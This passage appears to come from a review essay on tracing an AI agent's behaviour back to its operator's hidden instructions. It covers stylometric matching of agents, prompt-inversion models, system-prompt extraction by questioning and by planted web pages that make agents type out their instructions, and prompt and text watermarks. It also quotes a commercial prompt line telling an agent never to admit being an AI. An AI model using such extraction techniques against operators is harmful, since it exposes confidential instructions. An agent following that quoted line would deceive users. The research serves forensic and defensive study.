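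The likelihood ratio of about 10 for fifty conversations is less certain than it looks. It is based on a cutoff that catches 76.1 percent of true matches, but an appendix lists a stricter cutoff that supposedly catches 89.9 percent with a false positive rate of 1.0 percent, a ratio above 90. Both can't be right for the same scores, because a stricter cutoff can't catch more matches. The stricter cutoff's figures, combined with a neighboring entry (96.2 percent caught, 4.8 percent false positives), would also require an AUC of at least 0.95, which is higher than White and colleagues report. The ratio of 10 is therefore safer to use.

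### What weakens the match

White and colleagues then varied the conditions, using GPT-4.1-nano as the agent's base model. Prompts are easiest to detect on this model, and the AUC from one pair of conversations starts at about 0.87 instead of 0.768. New topics, a different detective, a different temperature and the removal of all punctuation each lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Having another model reword every reply lowered it by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations raised it to 0.94. In a separate test, a cross-encoder trained on three base models reached an AUC of 0.75 on agents built on the other three.

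Shortening the conversations lowered the AUC more. It was 0.82 with only the agent's first two replies, 0.69 with only the first, and 0.61 with only the third.

Agents were harder to tell apart later in long conversations. White and colleagues recorded 700 conversations of 24 turns and compared them three turns at a time. The opening turns gave an AUC of 0.88, but passages that reached past the sixth turn gave 0.77, and a majority vote over all those later passages gave only 0.82. They don't establish why. The agent may drift from its persona as the conversation grows, or the conversation may move on from the greetings and offers of help in which a persona shows most. Either would make the agent in the gym case harder to identify if it keeps its earlier messages in context, because the messages might not have become cruel until the thirtieth night.

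### Airlines and scammers

To test the method outside the laboratory, White and colleagues collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chat assistants in August 2026. They replaced the airlines' names with "the airline" and swapped destinations, airport codes, flight prefixes and currencies for others. In the strictest version of the test, which also dropped the first turn, the cross-encoder reached an AUC of 0.867 with one comparison and 0.927 with fifty. At the cutoff used for the fifty-comparison version, it correctly identified 60 percent of same-airline pairs, and the published accuracy figures imply a false positive rate of about 8.5 percent.

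This is a good result for recognizing an airline's assistant, but weak evidence that anyone can recognize its prompt. The companies didn't disclose their prompts or base models, so "same agent" here means "same airline". Two airlines may well use different base models, which White and colleagues had already shown are easy to tell apart. Airlines also have different baggage rules, help pages for the assistant to draw on, and software for deciding when to offer a menu or hand over to a human. Changing city names removes little of this variation. The cross-encoder was trained only on pairs with the same base model, but it could still respond to these other differences.

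The test also covers only five airlines, so a single odd chatbot could account for much of the score. White and colleagues built 1,800 pairs from 250 conversations and warn against treating the pairs as independent. A more informative test would compare one airline's assistant before and after changing only its prompt, or two airlines that rent the same chatbot from the same supplier.

The other field test used conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. It had 471 pairs of conversations in which the same account had written the scam messages in both. The researchers reshuffled the same conversations within each platform to make 471 different-account pairs. Each conversation therefore appears equally often in both groups, so the classifier can't succeed by recognizing a platform or a conversation that appears in many pairs.

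The AUC on the raw text was 0.96, but much of that came from scammers sending the same message to several people. After the researchers removed 3,734 repeated messages and randomized personal names, the AUC was 0.81 according to the results section, or 0.87 according to the introduction. This cleaning makes sense for testing the cross-encoder, but an investigator would want to keep the repeated messages. A distinctive paragraph that appears word for word in two conversations is better evidence of a common source than a neural network's score, and much easier to explain.

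This test labels agents by account, which may not match the prompt behind them. A gang may run one prompt through forty accounts, in which case some of the "different" pairs came from the same agent and the test counted correct matches as errors. An account may also change its prompt, or switch from a program to a person once the victim mentions money. Some of the suspected scammers may have been people working from a script. These problems could raise or lower the score, so 0.81 may overstate or understate how well the method matches prompts.

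### Owners and their agents

Nobody knew the operators' instructions in the airline and scam data. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) didn't know them either, but in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* they compared agents with the operators themselves. They studied Moltbook, a social network where agents built with OpenClaw post and comment. Each agent's profile can link to its owner's Twitter account, which let the researchers match 10,659 agents with the people who ran them. They measured 43 features of both, including topics, moral vocabulary, emotion, sentence length and use of capitals.

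For 37 of the 43 features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher, but the associations were weak. The median rank correlation over all features was 0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The strongest was 0.174, for the share of capital letters. Squaring 0.174 gives 0.03, so even for this feature an owner's rank accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the agents' ranks, which is too little to pick one owner out of ten thousand. The associations disappeared when the researchers reassigned agents to owners at random, so they depend on the particular owner and not just on a shared interest in cryptocurrency.

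It is also unclear how the owner's habits reach the agent. Luo and colleagues think much of the effect comes from everyday use, as the agent reads its owner's files and messages, because the effect persists among agents whose owners wrote no bio. But the bio is only a public profile, and an owner who left it blank could still have written a detailed persona in OpenClaw's private instruction files. The study therefore can't separate the effect of written instructions from that of everyday use. If Luo and colleagues are right, though, some of what looks like a trace of the prompt comes from the owner's documents and chats, without the owner having chosen to put it there.

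Of the agents studied, 34.6 percent revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as occupation, health or finances, that was not in their public profiles. An investigator trying to identify an agent's owner would probably learn more by looking for such facts in its posts than by measuring its use of capital letters.

### Coding agents

Agents that write software often leave a public record of what they say and do. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. A pull request has a title, a description, the changed code, and a series of commits, which are saved steps, each with a short message. The data came from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and included 33,580 pull requests from five products (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 6,618 from accounts that the dataset labeled human.

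Ghaleb converted the text and code of pull requests into vectors and added 41 behavioral measures, such as the number of files changed and the length of commit messages. He then trained a small neural network to place pull requests from the same product close together and those from different products far apart. The program assigns each new pull request to the product whose average position is nearest.

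The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of a product's pull requests that the program finds with the share of pull requests it assigns to that product that belong there. The program scored 0.957 when products were weighted by how common they were and 0.840 when all five counted equally. The weighted score was higher because Codex, which was easy to recognize, supplied 65 percent of the data, while Claude Code supplied 1.4 percent and scored only 0.556.

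Almost all of the information that distinguished the agents was in the prose. On a balanced sample, titles, descriptions and commit messages together scored 0.890, everything except the code scored 0.909, and the code alone scored 0.589. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and none did well. Studies of human programmers, by contrast, had found that people can be identified by their code. Ghaleb suggests that agents aim for conventional code and differ mainly in how they describe it.

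Some products add a signature to their work, such as the line "Generated with Claude Code" or a link to the vendor's site. Ghaleb removed these signatures, then every remaining mention of the product's name. The weighted score on text fell only from 0.973 to 0.947, but Claude Code's fell from 0.717 to 0.446. Researchers need to remove signatures before measuring style, because a footer can be mistaken for a habit of writing long messages. With signatures included, 55 percent of Copilot's commit messages ran over several lines, compared with 2 percent once they were removed.

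Each of AgenTag's five classes pools pull requests from many developers, who gave the same product different tasks and different standing instructions. The program learns what those pull requests have in common and learns to disregard whatever one developer's instructions added. The shared features come from the base model, the vendor's own prompt and the vendor's software. For example, 97 percent of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan". Either a line in GitHub's prompt or a line of ordinary code could produce this, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

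Ghaleb acknowledges that custom prompts and project files such as CLAUDE.md, where developers write instructions for the agent, can change its style, but leaves measuring the effect to future work. When the program classified pull requests from projects it had not trained on, the equal-weight score on text fell from 0.805 to 0.738. Project instructions could explain part of the drop, but so could each project's subject matter and its conventions for writing descriptions.

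When Ghaleb trained the program on the earliest 70 percent of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, the equal-weight score fell to 0.749 and Claude Code's score fell to 0.43, even though all the pull requests came from a span of about seven months. Vendors change their models and templates, so a reference sample may not represent the same product six months later.

Account labels were unreliable here, as they may be in the scam data. Of the 6,618 pull requests labeled human, 334 contained explicit signs of an AI agent, because developers often run an agent on their own machine and submit the result under their own name. The program separated human from AI pull requests with an F1 score of 0.89. Among those labeled human, the ones it rated most likely to be AI-written were about eight times as likely as average to contain such signs.

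### Web agents

A website can record a visiting agent's behavior in much more detail than GitHub can. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site of seven test pages and recorded every click, keystroke, scroll and mouse movement. They also recorded the timing of requests, the settings the browser uses to open an encrypted connection (TLS), and the HTTP headers it sends with each request, all of which are available to a site before any clicking starts.

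The pages were meant to reveal differences in how agents perceive a site. On one, a button appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. On another, a quiz's answer buttons have hidden labels that don't match their visible text. Six agents went through the pages 30 times each, and 30 human volunteers went through them once each. Three of the agents were open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and three were the computer-using versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

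On-page behavior identified the visitor correctly in all 210 runs. The other layers were less accurate, at 86 percent for timing, 82 percent for HTTP and 77 percent for TLS. These three figures also include 90 visits by traditional web crawlers, which don't run the script that records behavior. Even with no errors in 210 runs, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.4 percent, and that limit applies only to the same pages, task and agent versions.

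Operator instructions can't explain this result, because Kang and colleagues gave every agent the same task prompt. The base model can't explain all of it either, because AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Those three differed in their harness, the software that shows the page to the model and carries out its decisions, including any prompt text built into it. Skyvern, for instance, fills in a form without keystrokes because its harness inserts the text directly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini typed character by character, but they differed in both model and harness, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

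Some of the network traces depend on the operator, though not on the operator's instructions. Browser Use and Skyvern listed their preferred encryption methods in a different order from the other four agents, and Kang and colleagues think this reflects the machine on which the agent ran. Such a trace might help link two attacks to one server. It would stay the same if the operator rewrote the whole prompt, but would change if the operator moved the agent to another machine.

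Kang and colleagues concede that their system would treat two agents with identical software and decision-making as one. If two gyms both ran Skyvern on the same model, their agents would probably look alike unless the gyms' instructions changed the agents' clicks. The experiment did not test this.

### Instructions as a disturbance

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, reversed the design by keeping the harness fixed and varying the model. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, then trained classifiers to identify the model from the timing and type of each action. F1 scores for the most recognizable models reached 0.96. The average across all models and tasks was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.75 for complete sessions. But a classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another. Training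 on both brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

Lugoloobi and colleagues' most useful result for tracing instructions comes from a test of defenses. They rewrote the prompt for one shopping task to prescribe a fixed browsing procedure. The score of a classifier trained on the original sessions fell from 0.917 to 0.443 on the new ones. The model and harness had not changed, so the instructions must have altered the agents' actions a great deal. When the classifier was retrained on the new sessions, it scored 0.955. The 14 models were therefore still distinguishable when they all followed the same procedure, so the instructions had not erased the models' own habits.

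In this experiment the instructions were noise to remove, and other research on agents' actions mostly treats them the same way. *AgentTrace* (2026) defines an agent as a model, system instructions, tools and the software that coordinates them, but tries to infer only the model. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 345,667 recorded runs and, after controlling for task and harness, attributes the stable part of an agent's behavior to its model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents a method for checking which model a coding agent uses, and treats the harness as a source of misleading evidence. None of these studies trained a classifier to tell two operators' prompts apart using only the agents' actions, with the model and harness held constant.

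Such a classifier's accuracy probably depends on how much freedom the harness leaves the agent, because an operator's prompt can have little effect on a sequence of actions that the software dictates. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) tested how easily one can predict a coding agent's next action. The predictions were right 82 percent of the time for Agentless, whose software fixes most of the sequence in advance, and 50 percent of the time for agents that let Claude 3.5 choose its own steps.

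How easy an instruction is to detect also depends on what it tells the agent to do. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a prompt that prescribed the browsing steps themselves, which is about the easiest kind of instruction to see in a record of clicks. An instruction to favor one seller might change only the last click of a long session, so an investigator would have to compare many purchases to notice it.

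## Experiments that reconstruct hidden instructions

White and colleagues' methods can pick a prompt from a list or match two agents, but they can't recover the text of an unknown prompt. An investigator can try to infer the text from the agent's ordinary outputs, such as the messages the gym's agent sent. If the agent answers strangers, the investigator can also question it and try to make it disclose the prompt. Inference can produce a prompt that would explain the outputs but that nobody wrote, and an agent under questioning may make up its answer.

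### Inference from probabilities

Most inference methods train a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from the target model's outputs. Researchers give the target model many known prompts, record its outputs, and train the inverter on the resulting pairs. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced this task for language models, using the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token as the inverter's input.

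They had reason to think those probabilities would be informative. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and measured how this changed the model's predictions later in the text. The effect on likely tokens soon faded, but small differences persisted in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in the output.

The inverter tries to recover prompts given to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. It splits Llama 2's list of 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces and feeds them to T5, a small language model, which guesses the prompt. The researchers trained the inverter on a collection of 2.33 million instructions and tested it on a held-out sample.

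Researchers score such guesses in several ways. Exact match is the share of prompts recovered word for word. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many of the guess's words and short phrases also occur in the original. Token F1 compares the words of the two texts but ignores their order. For cosine similarity, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, with similar meanings producing vectors that are close together. The score is based on the angle between the two vectors.

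Morris and colleagues' inverter recovered 27 percent of prompts exactly, with a BLEU score of 59. On the chat version of Llama 2, it recovered 23 percent. An inverter given the text of one response instead of the probabilities recovered none exactly and had a BLEU score of 26, but its cosine similarity was still 90 out of 100. They also asked GPT-4 to guess prompts from the most probable next tokens. It got none right, but its cosine similarity was 79. With that embedding model, wrong guesses can therefore have a similarity in the high seventies.

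Vendors rarely publish the full list of next-token probabilities. Some let callers raise the probability of a chosen token. A caller can then work out the token's original probability by finding how large a boost is needed to make the model pick it. Doing this for the whole vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of calls per prompt.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, PILS, that needs fewer probabilities for each generated token and uses more tokens as evidence. A model computes its probabilities from a much shorter hidden state, so a few thousand of them determine the rest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 values would be enough to determine all 100,277. PILS gives the inverter these compressed values for dozens of successive tokens instead of one. This helps because some parts of a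 prompt have no detectable effect until later in the response. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only after the model had generated "fear".

PILS recovered 51 percent of general instructions to Llama 2 Chat. On a set of coding requests unlike its training data, it recovered 60 percent, compared with 17 percent for the best earlier method. Chat models tend to restate a request while answering it, perhaps especially when the request is about coding.

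The gains depended on knowing the target model. Nazir and colleagues applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, another company's model. The inverter's token F1 on general instructions was 38, compared with 61 for a method that reads only text. The researchers suspect the inverter had learned peculiarities of Llama 2's probabilities. An investigator with access to the model's internals would have even better evidence. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, conclude that the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2 are as sensitive as the original text.

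### Inference from text alone

The woman who got the gym's messages has only text, without probabilities. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) presents output2prompt, a method designed for that situation. It compensates for the missing probabilities by reading 64 outputs produced under the same prompt. It processes each output separately to keep the computation manageable, then combines the results to write a single prompt. Increasing the number of outputs from 64 to 256 raised the BLEU score only from 56.8 to 57.7.

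The table shows how often each method recovered the exact wording of a request to Llama 2 Chat, as Nazir and colleagues report it.

| Method | Evidence it uses | General instructions | Coding requests | Requests to a general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| output2prompt | Text of 64 outputs | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| PILS | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51% | 60% | 13% |

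Even the best method missed 87 percent of the assistant requests, which, like the coding requests, differed from the training data.

Later methods need less text. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that works from five outputs and trains no inverter, whereas building output2prompt's training set took 1.92 million calls to a language model. On one set of system prompts, the newer method's cosine similarity was 2.3 percent higher than output2prompt's when measured with one embedding model and 8.1 percent higher with another, so the size of the improvement depends on the embedding model used.

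Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, reconstructed prompts from a single response. They had the target model generate text starting from every token in its vocabulary, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on real prompts and responses, the new model can work backwards from the end of a response to its beginning, then keep going to generate a prompt. Running it several times produces several different prompts. Suhail and colleagues count any prompt as a solution if it would lead the target model to give a similar response. This standard suits someone who wants to know which prompts lead to a bad output, but an investigator wants the prompt that the operator wrote.

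### System prompts are harder

Most of the test prompts so far were user requests, often a sentence or two long. An operator's standing instructions are longer, and they shape a response without being its subject. Nazir and colleagues tried PILS on two public collections of system prompts, one of role-playing instructions and the other of prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customized chatbots. PILS had a BLEU score of 79 on general instructions, but only 8 on the first collection and 11 on the second. Further training on 50 examples from each collection helped, but the GPT Store score reached only 16. Nazir and colleagues think the scores were low mainly because vendors train chat models not to reveal system messages.

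*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest scores on system prompts. Ye, Hu and colleagues reason that a model that can turn prompts into responses has already learned much of what is needed to recover prompts from responses, so they use the target model itself, unchanged, to write the reconstruction. A small encoder converts the observed outputs into vectors that the target model reads in place of text. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different outputs from the same prompt, then learns to produce vectors from which the target model writes the correct prompt. Like SALVE, the method needs the target model's weights.

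Ye and colleagues tested it on eight sets of user prompts and one set of system prompts, with 500 test prompts from each. It recovered 10.4 percent of user prompts exactly. On the system prompts, the results depended almost entirely on the measure:

| Measure, on 500 system prompts | Ye and colleagues' method | output2prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.4% | 0% |
| BLEU | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 92.8 | 91.4 |
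| Judged a good match by GPT-4o | 94.2% | 79.2% |

A summary of this experiment could truthfully report a success rate of either 94 percent or 0.4 percent (two prompts out of 500).

The higher figure is also easier to reach than it sounds, because GPT-3.5 wrote all the system prompts in that set. Zhang and colleagues knew of no large public collection of real ones, so they gave GPT-3.5 the names and descriptions of about 26,000 GPT Store chatbots and had it write a prompt of roughly 200 tokens for each. An inverter trained on 15,000 of these learns how GPT-3.5 writes such prompts. If it can infer from the outputs that a chatbot plans vegetarian meals, it can fill in most of the rest. A prompt that a gym manager typed in a hurry and amended after complaints would be much less predictable.

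### Getting the agent to disclose its prompt

The system prompt is part of the text that a model reads, so the model can repeat it, and researchers have found many ways to make it do so. Some present the request in an unusual form that the model's safety training didn't cover. Others use persuasion, or approach the subject gradually over several messages. The boundary between getting a model to repeat its prompt and inferring the prompt from its answers isn't sharp, since the "ordinary" queries that output2prompt used to recover system prompts asked the assistant to describe itself and suggest uses for itself.

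Zheng, Wu and colleagues automated this kind of questioning in *Just Ask*, first released in January 2026. Their agent has 28 strategies, half using a single message and half a longer conversation. It tracks which ones work on each target and favors them, while still trying those it has used less. They ran it on 41 commercial models and report that it succeeded on all of them, 33 with a single request.

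Zheng and colleagues judged success by consistency. They ran one strategy twice and measured the cosine similarity of the two answers, did the same for answers to different strategies, and averaged the results. An average of 0.7 or more counted as a successful extraction. All 41 models passed at that threshold, but only 19 would have passed at 0.85. By their own grading, only xAI's Grok gave its prompt word for word, while 29 percent of the models gave detailed rules and 68 percent gave only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

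Consistency is weak evidence here because the same model gives every answer. Two employees of the gym who separately described the manager's instructions might give independent accounts, but a model that has learned a standard way of describing itself in training will give much the same description whatever its prompt contains. In an example Zheng and colleagues use to explain the method, two answers both describe an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest and that declines harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, which counts as a success with high confidence, although almost any commercial chatbot could have given either answer.

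Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to disclose. Zheng and colleagues accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors' models, and a model called this way often receives only the caller's instructions. A model asked to recite instructions it doesn't have may still make some up.

There is direct evidence that some answers were invented. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one under any strategy. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named DeepSeek as its developer under three strategies, OpenAI under a fourth, and StepFun only under a fifth. It still counted as a success because its consistency score was 0.77. Zheng and colleagues think that such models were trained on other companies' outputs. They also acknowledge that the score measures agreement, not accuracy, when no public copy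 of the prompt exists.

The researchers could check some of the extracted prompts against other copies. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code includes several subagents with their own prompts, which other people had recovered by taking apart the published software package. The prompt extracted from a subagent that searches files had a similarity of 0.94 to the package's text, and both contained the same ban on creating, changing or deleting files. For Grok, the similarity to the prompt that xAI had published was 0.89. These checks show that questioning can recover a real prompt. But Grok was the only model that recited its prompt, and Claude Code had disclosed its own when simply asked, so the checks are weak evidence about the models that gave generic answers. On two other coding tools with public source code, the agent scored 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI.

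Zheng and colleagues also ran a controlled test on four leading models, using system prompts they wrote themselves. The average similarity between extracted and true prompts was 0.72. Asking the model to keep the prompt secret lowered it to 0.68, and listing the known attacks in the prompt lowered it to 0.59. They conclude that no defense fully worked. However, they had based the test prompts on what the models said about themselves in the earlier experiment, so a model that ignored its prompt and gave its usual self-description would also have scored well. They did not test the models without a system prompt, so the results can't show how much of the 0.59 was leakage.

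### Longer prompts and hidden reasoning

Commercial prompts now often run to thousands of tokens and include descriptions of tools, step-by-step procedures and safety rules. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this makes extraction, using 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest described a persona in about 100 tokens. The next levels added formatting rules, tools and multi-step logic, then defenses against extraction. The most complex were commercial prompts of 4,000 tokens or more, taken partly from collections of leaks. As complexity rose, an existing attack became gradually less accurate on all five measures. This decline can't be attributed to length alone, because the longer prompts also contained more kinds of instructions and, from the fourth level on, defenses.

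Hiding part of the output had a similar effect. Li and colleagues had the model produce reasoning, tool calls and a final answer, then used a script to remove everything except the answer. The same attack did worse, especially at recovering overall meaning. The gym's former member also sees only the finished messages.

Li and colleagues' own method, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of the sections that system prompts usually have, such as a role, a list of tools and an output format. It fills in an outline first, then sends the target questions about one section at a time, basing each question on what it has already recovered. Another language model compares each answer with the template to identify what is still missing. The template can bias the search toward what it lists. Li and colleagues report that the search can get stuck on instructions that the true prompt doesn't contain. Their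 program restarts when the answers keep adding new words while the search continues in the same direction, which they take as a sign that the target's answers are made up.

On the 150 chatbot prompts, with GPT-4o as the target, ExtraHerO's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 75 to the originals and contained 31 percent of their keywords, compared with 20 percent for the best competing method. Li and colleagues also tested the effect of adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt. In that test, ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 50 percent to 15 percent, while its similarity fell only from 81 to 73.

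One of ExtraHerO's best reconstructions included instructions that were not in the true prompt. That prompt named three tools and told a warehouse inventory bot to check predicted demand if stock fell below ten units, and to reorder if demand was high. ExtraHerO recovered the tools, the threshold and the order of the steps, and scored 100 percent on keywords. But it also added that the bot must consider supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance. If the warehouse were accused of breaking a safety rule, someone could cite that reconstruction as proof that the company had told its bot to follow the rules.

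Li and colleagues then tested six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers. An outsider normally sees only what these agents click and type, and can learn very little about a prompt from clicks. So the researchers built web pages with visible text that induced the agent to type out its instructions. The method therefore works only if the agent can type and visits a page the investigator controls.

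ExtraHerO's keyword scores on the six agents ranged from 4 to 77 percent, and most of the competing methods recovered no keywords. Li and colleagues were trying to recover text written by the developers of AppAgent, Browser Use and the other published frameworks, rather than instructions from an operator like the gym manager. Two gyms using Browser Use would have the same developer-written text.

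### When a wrong reconstruction scores higher

The agent results also show how uninformative a similarity score can be. On one of the phone agents, a competing method's output had a cosine similarity of 74 to the true prompt but contained none of the prompt's keywords. Nazir and colleagues had stopped reporting cosine similarity because nearly all the values were high. But counting shared words can be even more misleading, as an example from Li and colleagues shows.

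In the example, the true prompt instructs an agent, while performing its task, to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarize scheduled events. The first reconstruction instructs the agent to refuse to do each of these things. The second is laid out with tags, like a configuration file, and names the calendar as the source and calls for future appointments and a short overview of the schedule. The first has a BLEU score of 59.11 and the second 2.54.

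This happens because BLEU measures how many of the reconstruction's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the original. If punctuation marks count as words, the reversed version has 31 words, and only seven are new: "must" once, and "refuse" and "to" three times each.

| Length of run | Runs in the reversed version | Also in the true prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 31 | 24 | 77% |
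| 2 words | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 3 words | 29 | 16 | 55% |
| 4 words | 28 | 12 | 43% |

BLEU multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.591, or 59.1 out of 100. It also penalizes reconstructions shorter than the original, but this one is longer. The formula gives "refuse" the same weight as "the". The faithful version replaces "meetings" with "appointments" and "summary" with "overview", so it gets almost no credit.

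BERTScore, which compares words by meaning and so can match synonyms, also scores the reversed version higher, at 96.7 against 86.5. Li and colleagues recommend comparing whole sentences and counting keywords instead, but they don't report either score for this example. A keyword count might not help, because it measures only how many of the original's keywords appear in the reconstruction. The reversed version contains "calendar", "meetings" and "summary", and adding "refuse" doesn't lower its score.

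Reversals matter because the instructions an investigator looks for are often prohibitions. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited system prompts from 88 commercial products, one of which contained the line "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." A reconstruction that dropped "NEVER" would instruct the agent to say it is an AI, yet would still match ten of the line's eleven words. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, losing that word would not noticeably change any of these scores.

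### What a reconstruction can prove

Anyone who offers a reconstruction as proof therefore has to show that particular sentences are accurate, and an average score for the whole text isn't enough. If an expert testifies that a reconstruction of the gym's prompt is 93 percent similar to the original, most of the similarity could come from the opening hours and the instruction to be friendly, while the dispute is about one line on guilt. The expert would also need the original to compute that figure, and if it is available, the court should read it instead. Without it, the expert can only report the method's average similarity on other prompts.

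An inferred prompt is also weak evidence of who was responsible. Suppose an inverter is given the woman's nightly messages and returns "make members feel guilty about leaving". The inverter was trained on outputs produced by known prompts, so, like SALVE, it can attribute the guilt to a prompt even if the operator's prompt didn't cause it. The reconstructed line is then a summary of the messages, written as an instruction, and adds nothing to them as evidence against the manager. Running the agent with that line and getting similar messages wouldn't help, because many different prompts could produce similar messages.

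When a model discloses its instructions, it at least draws on the text in its context, but that text can include a user's request or a planted comment as well as the operator's instructions. The text may also have changed since the agent sent the messages.

Details that nobody could guess from the agent's behavior are better evidence. Examples include the warehouse bot's threshold of ten units, the exact name of an internal tool, or a phrase planted as a prompt watermark. An investigator could also measure how often the method invents the disputed line by building agents on the same base model, some with the line about guilt and some without, and applying the same procedure to all of them. If the line turned up in 60 percent of the reconstructions for agents that had it and in 20 percent for agents that didn't, finding it would have a likelihood ratio of 3. An investigator can't calculate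 this ratio from scores averaged over whole prompts.

Even a reconstruction too weak to prove anything can help an investigator decide what to request. A request for "the version of the prompt that mentions guilt, as of 14 January" is harder to evade than a request for all relevant documents. The investigator can then check the reconstructed wording against the vendor's logs or the gym's files.

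## Marks planted in advance

A detail nobody could guess is strong evidence of where a text came from. An investigator can't count on finding one by luck, but someone who expects a dispute can plant one beforehand. Such a planted signal is usually called a watermark, a pattern that most readers don't notice but that someone with the right key can check. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) follows the idea from digital images, audio and video to language models, where one use is tracing a text to the model that generated it.

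A mark can reveal different things about an agent depending on who planted it. A vendor can mark the text its models generate, a prompt's owner can mark the prompt, a builder can mark the choices their agent makes, and an outsider can mark what the agent reads.

### Marks in the vendor's text

*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) credits the basic text watermark to a 2023 paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before drawing each token, the vendor's software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key and changes as the text goes on. The software then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely and draws the next token as usual.

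Suppose the gym's agent is about to write either "miss" or "need", with equal probability, and only "miss" is green. Adding 1 to the log-odds of "miss" raises its probability from 50 to 73 percent. If "need" were almost certain, the same addition would change very little, so the mark builds up mainly where more than one word is likely.

To check a text, the vendor recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 tokens of unmarked text will contain 100 green ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens is well above that:

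z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the count and its expected value. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high by chance. A 40-token message with the same share of green tokens would have 26 of them, compared with an expected 20. Its z-score would be only 1.9, which about one in 35 unmarked messages would reach. A month of the gym's nightly messages could therefore provide strong evidence of a mark, even though a single message would provide little.

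Google applied a related watermark, SynthID-Text, to nearly twenty million Gemini responses in a live test cited by An and colleagues. Paraphrasing or translating a marked text weakens the signal, because the replacement words are chosen without regard to the green lists.

The main limitation for tracing instructions is that the vendor's software adds the same mark whoever wrote the prompt. Two gyms, one with a polite prompt and one with a cruel prompt, would send messages with the same mark. Chocron and colleagues conclude that a text watermark can at best show which model produced a text, not which account. A vendor could try to get around this by giving each account its own key, but it would then have to test a disputed text against every key. With a million accounts and a cutoff of 4.24, about 11 keys would match by chance, so the vendor would need longer texts and a stricter cutoff.

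### Marks in a prompt

An operator who has paid for a good prompt may worry that a competitor will copy it. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark a prompt so that its owner can check a suspect's product for it by sending one query and reading the reply. The method is intended for prompts that a program has tuned for a particular model, which often contain strings no person would write. The owner needs access to that model's weights to plant the mark.

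1. **Auxiliary tokens.** The owner inserts five extra tokens into the prompt, at a point where the model's attention scores are low, so that they disturb its normal work as little as possible.
2. **A verification query and a mark.** The query is a string of five tokens. The mark is a string of three tokens that the model should produce when it receives the query under this prompt, and hardly ever otherwise. One of the marks was "WORLDalipicker". The mark can use only tokens that occur in the prompt and not in the query, because otherwise any chatbot that repeated part of the query might seem to match.
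3. **A repeating signal.** Sampling is random, so the model may begin its reply with something else. The owner therefore tunes the prompt to produce the mark twice, with a padding token after each copy, which gives the model a second chance. When Yang and colleagues used only one copy in a test on one model, the average similarity between the output and the mark fell from 100 to 42 percent.
4. **Cover tokens.** A thief could delete tokens one at a time and drop any that the prompt doesn't need. To prevent this, the owner also changes five of the most influential tokens in the original prompt, so that the prompt works badly once the auxiliary tokens are gone.
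5. **A joint search.** A program uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for each adjustable token and keeps those that work best. It alternates between the prompt, the query and the mark until a full round changes nothing. This took between 11 and 43 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the model.

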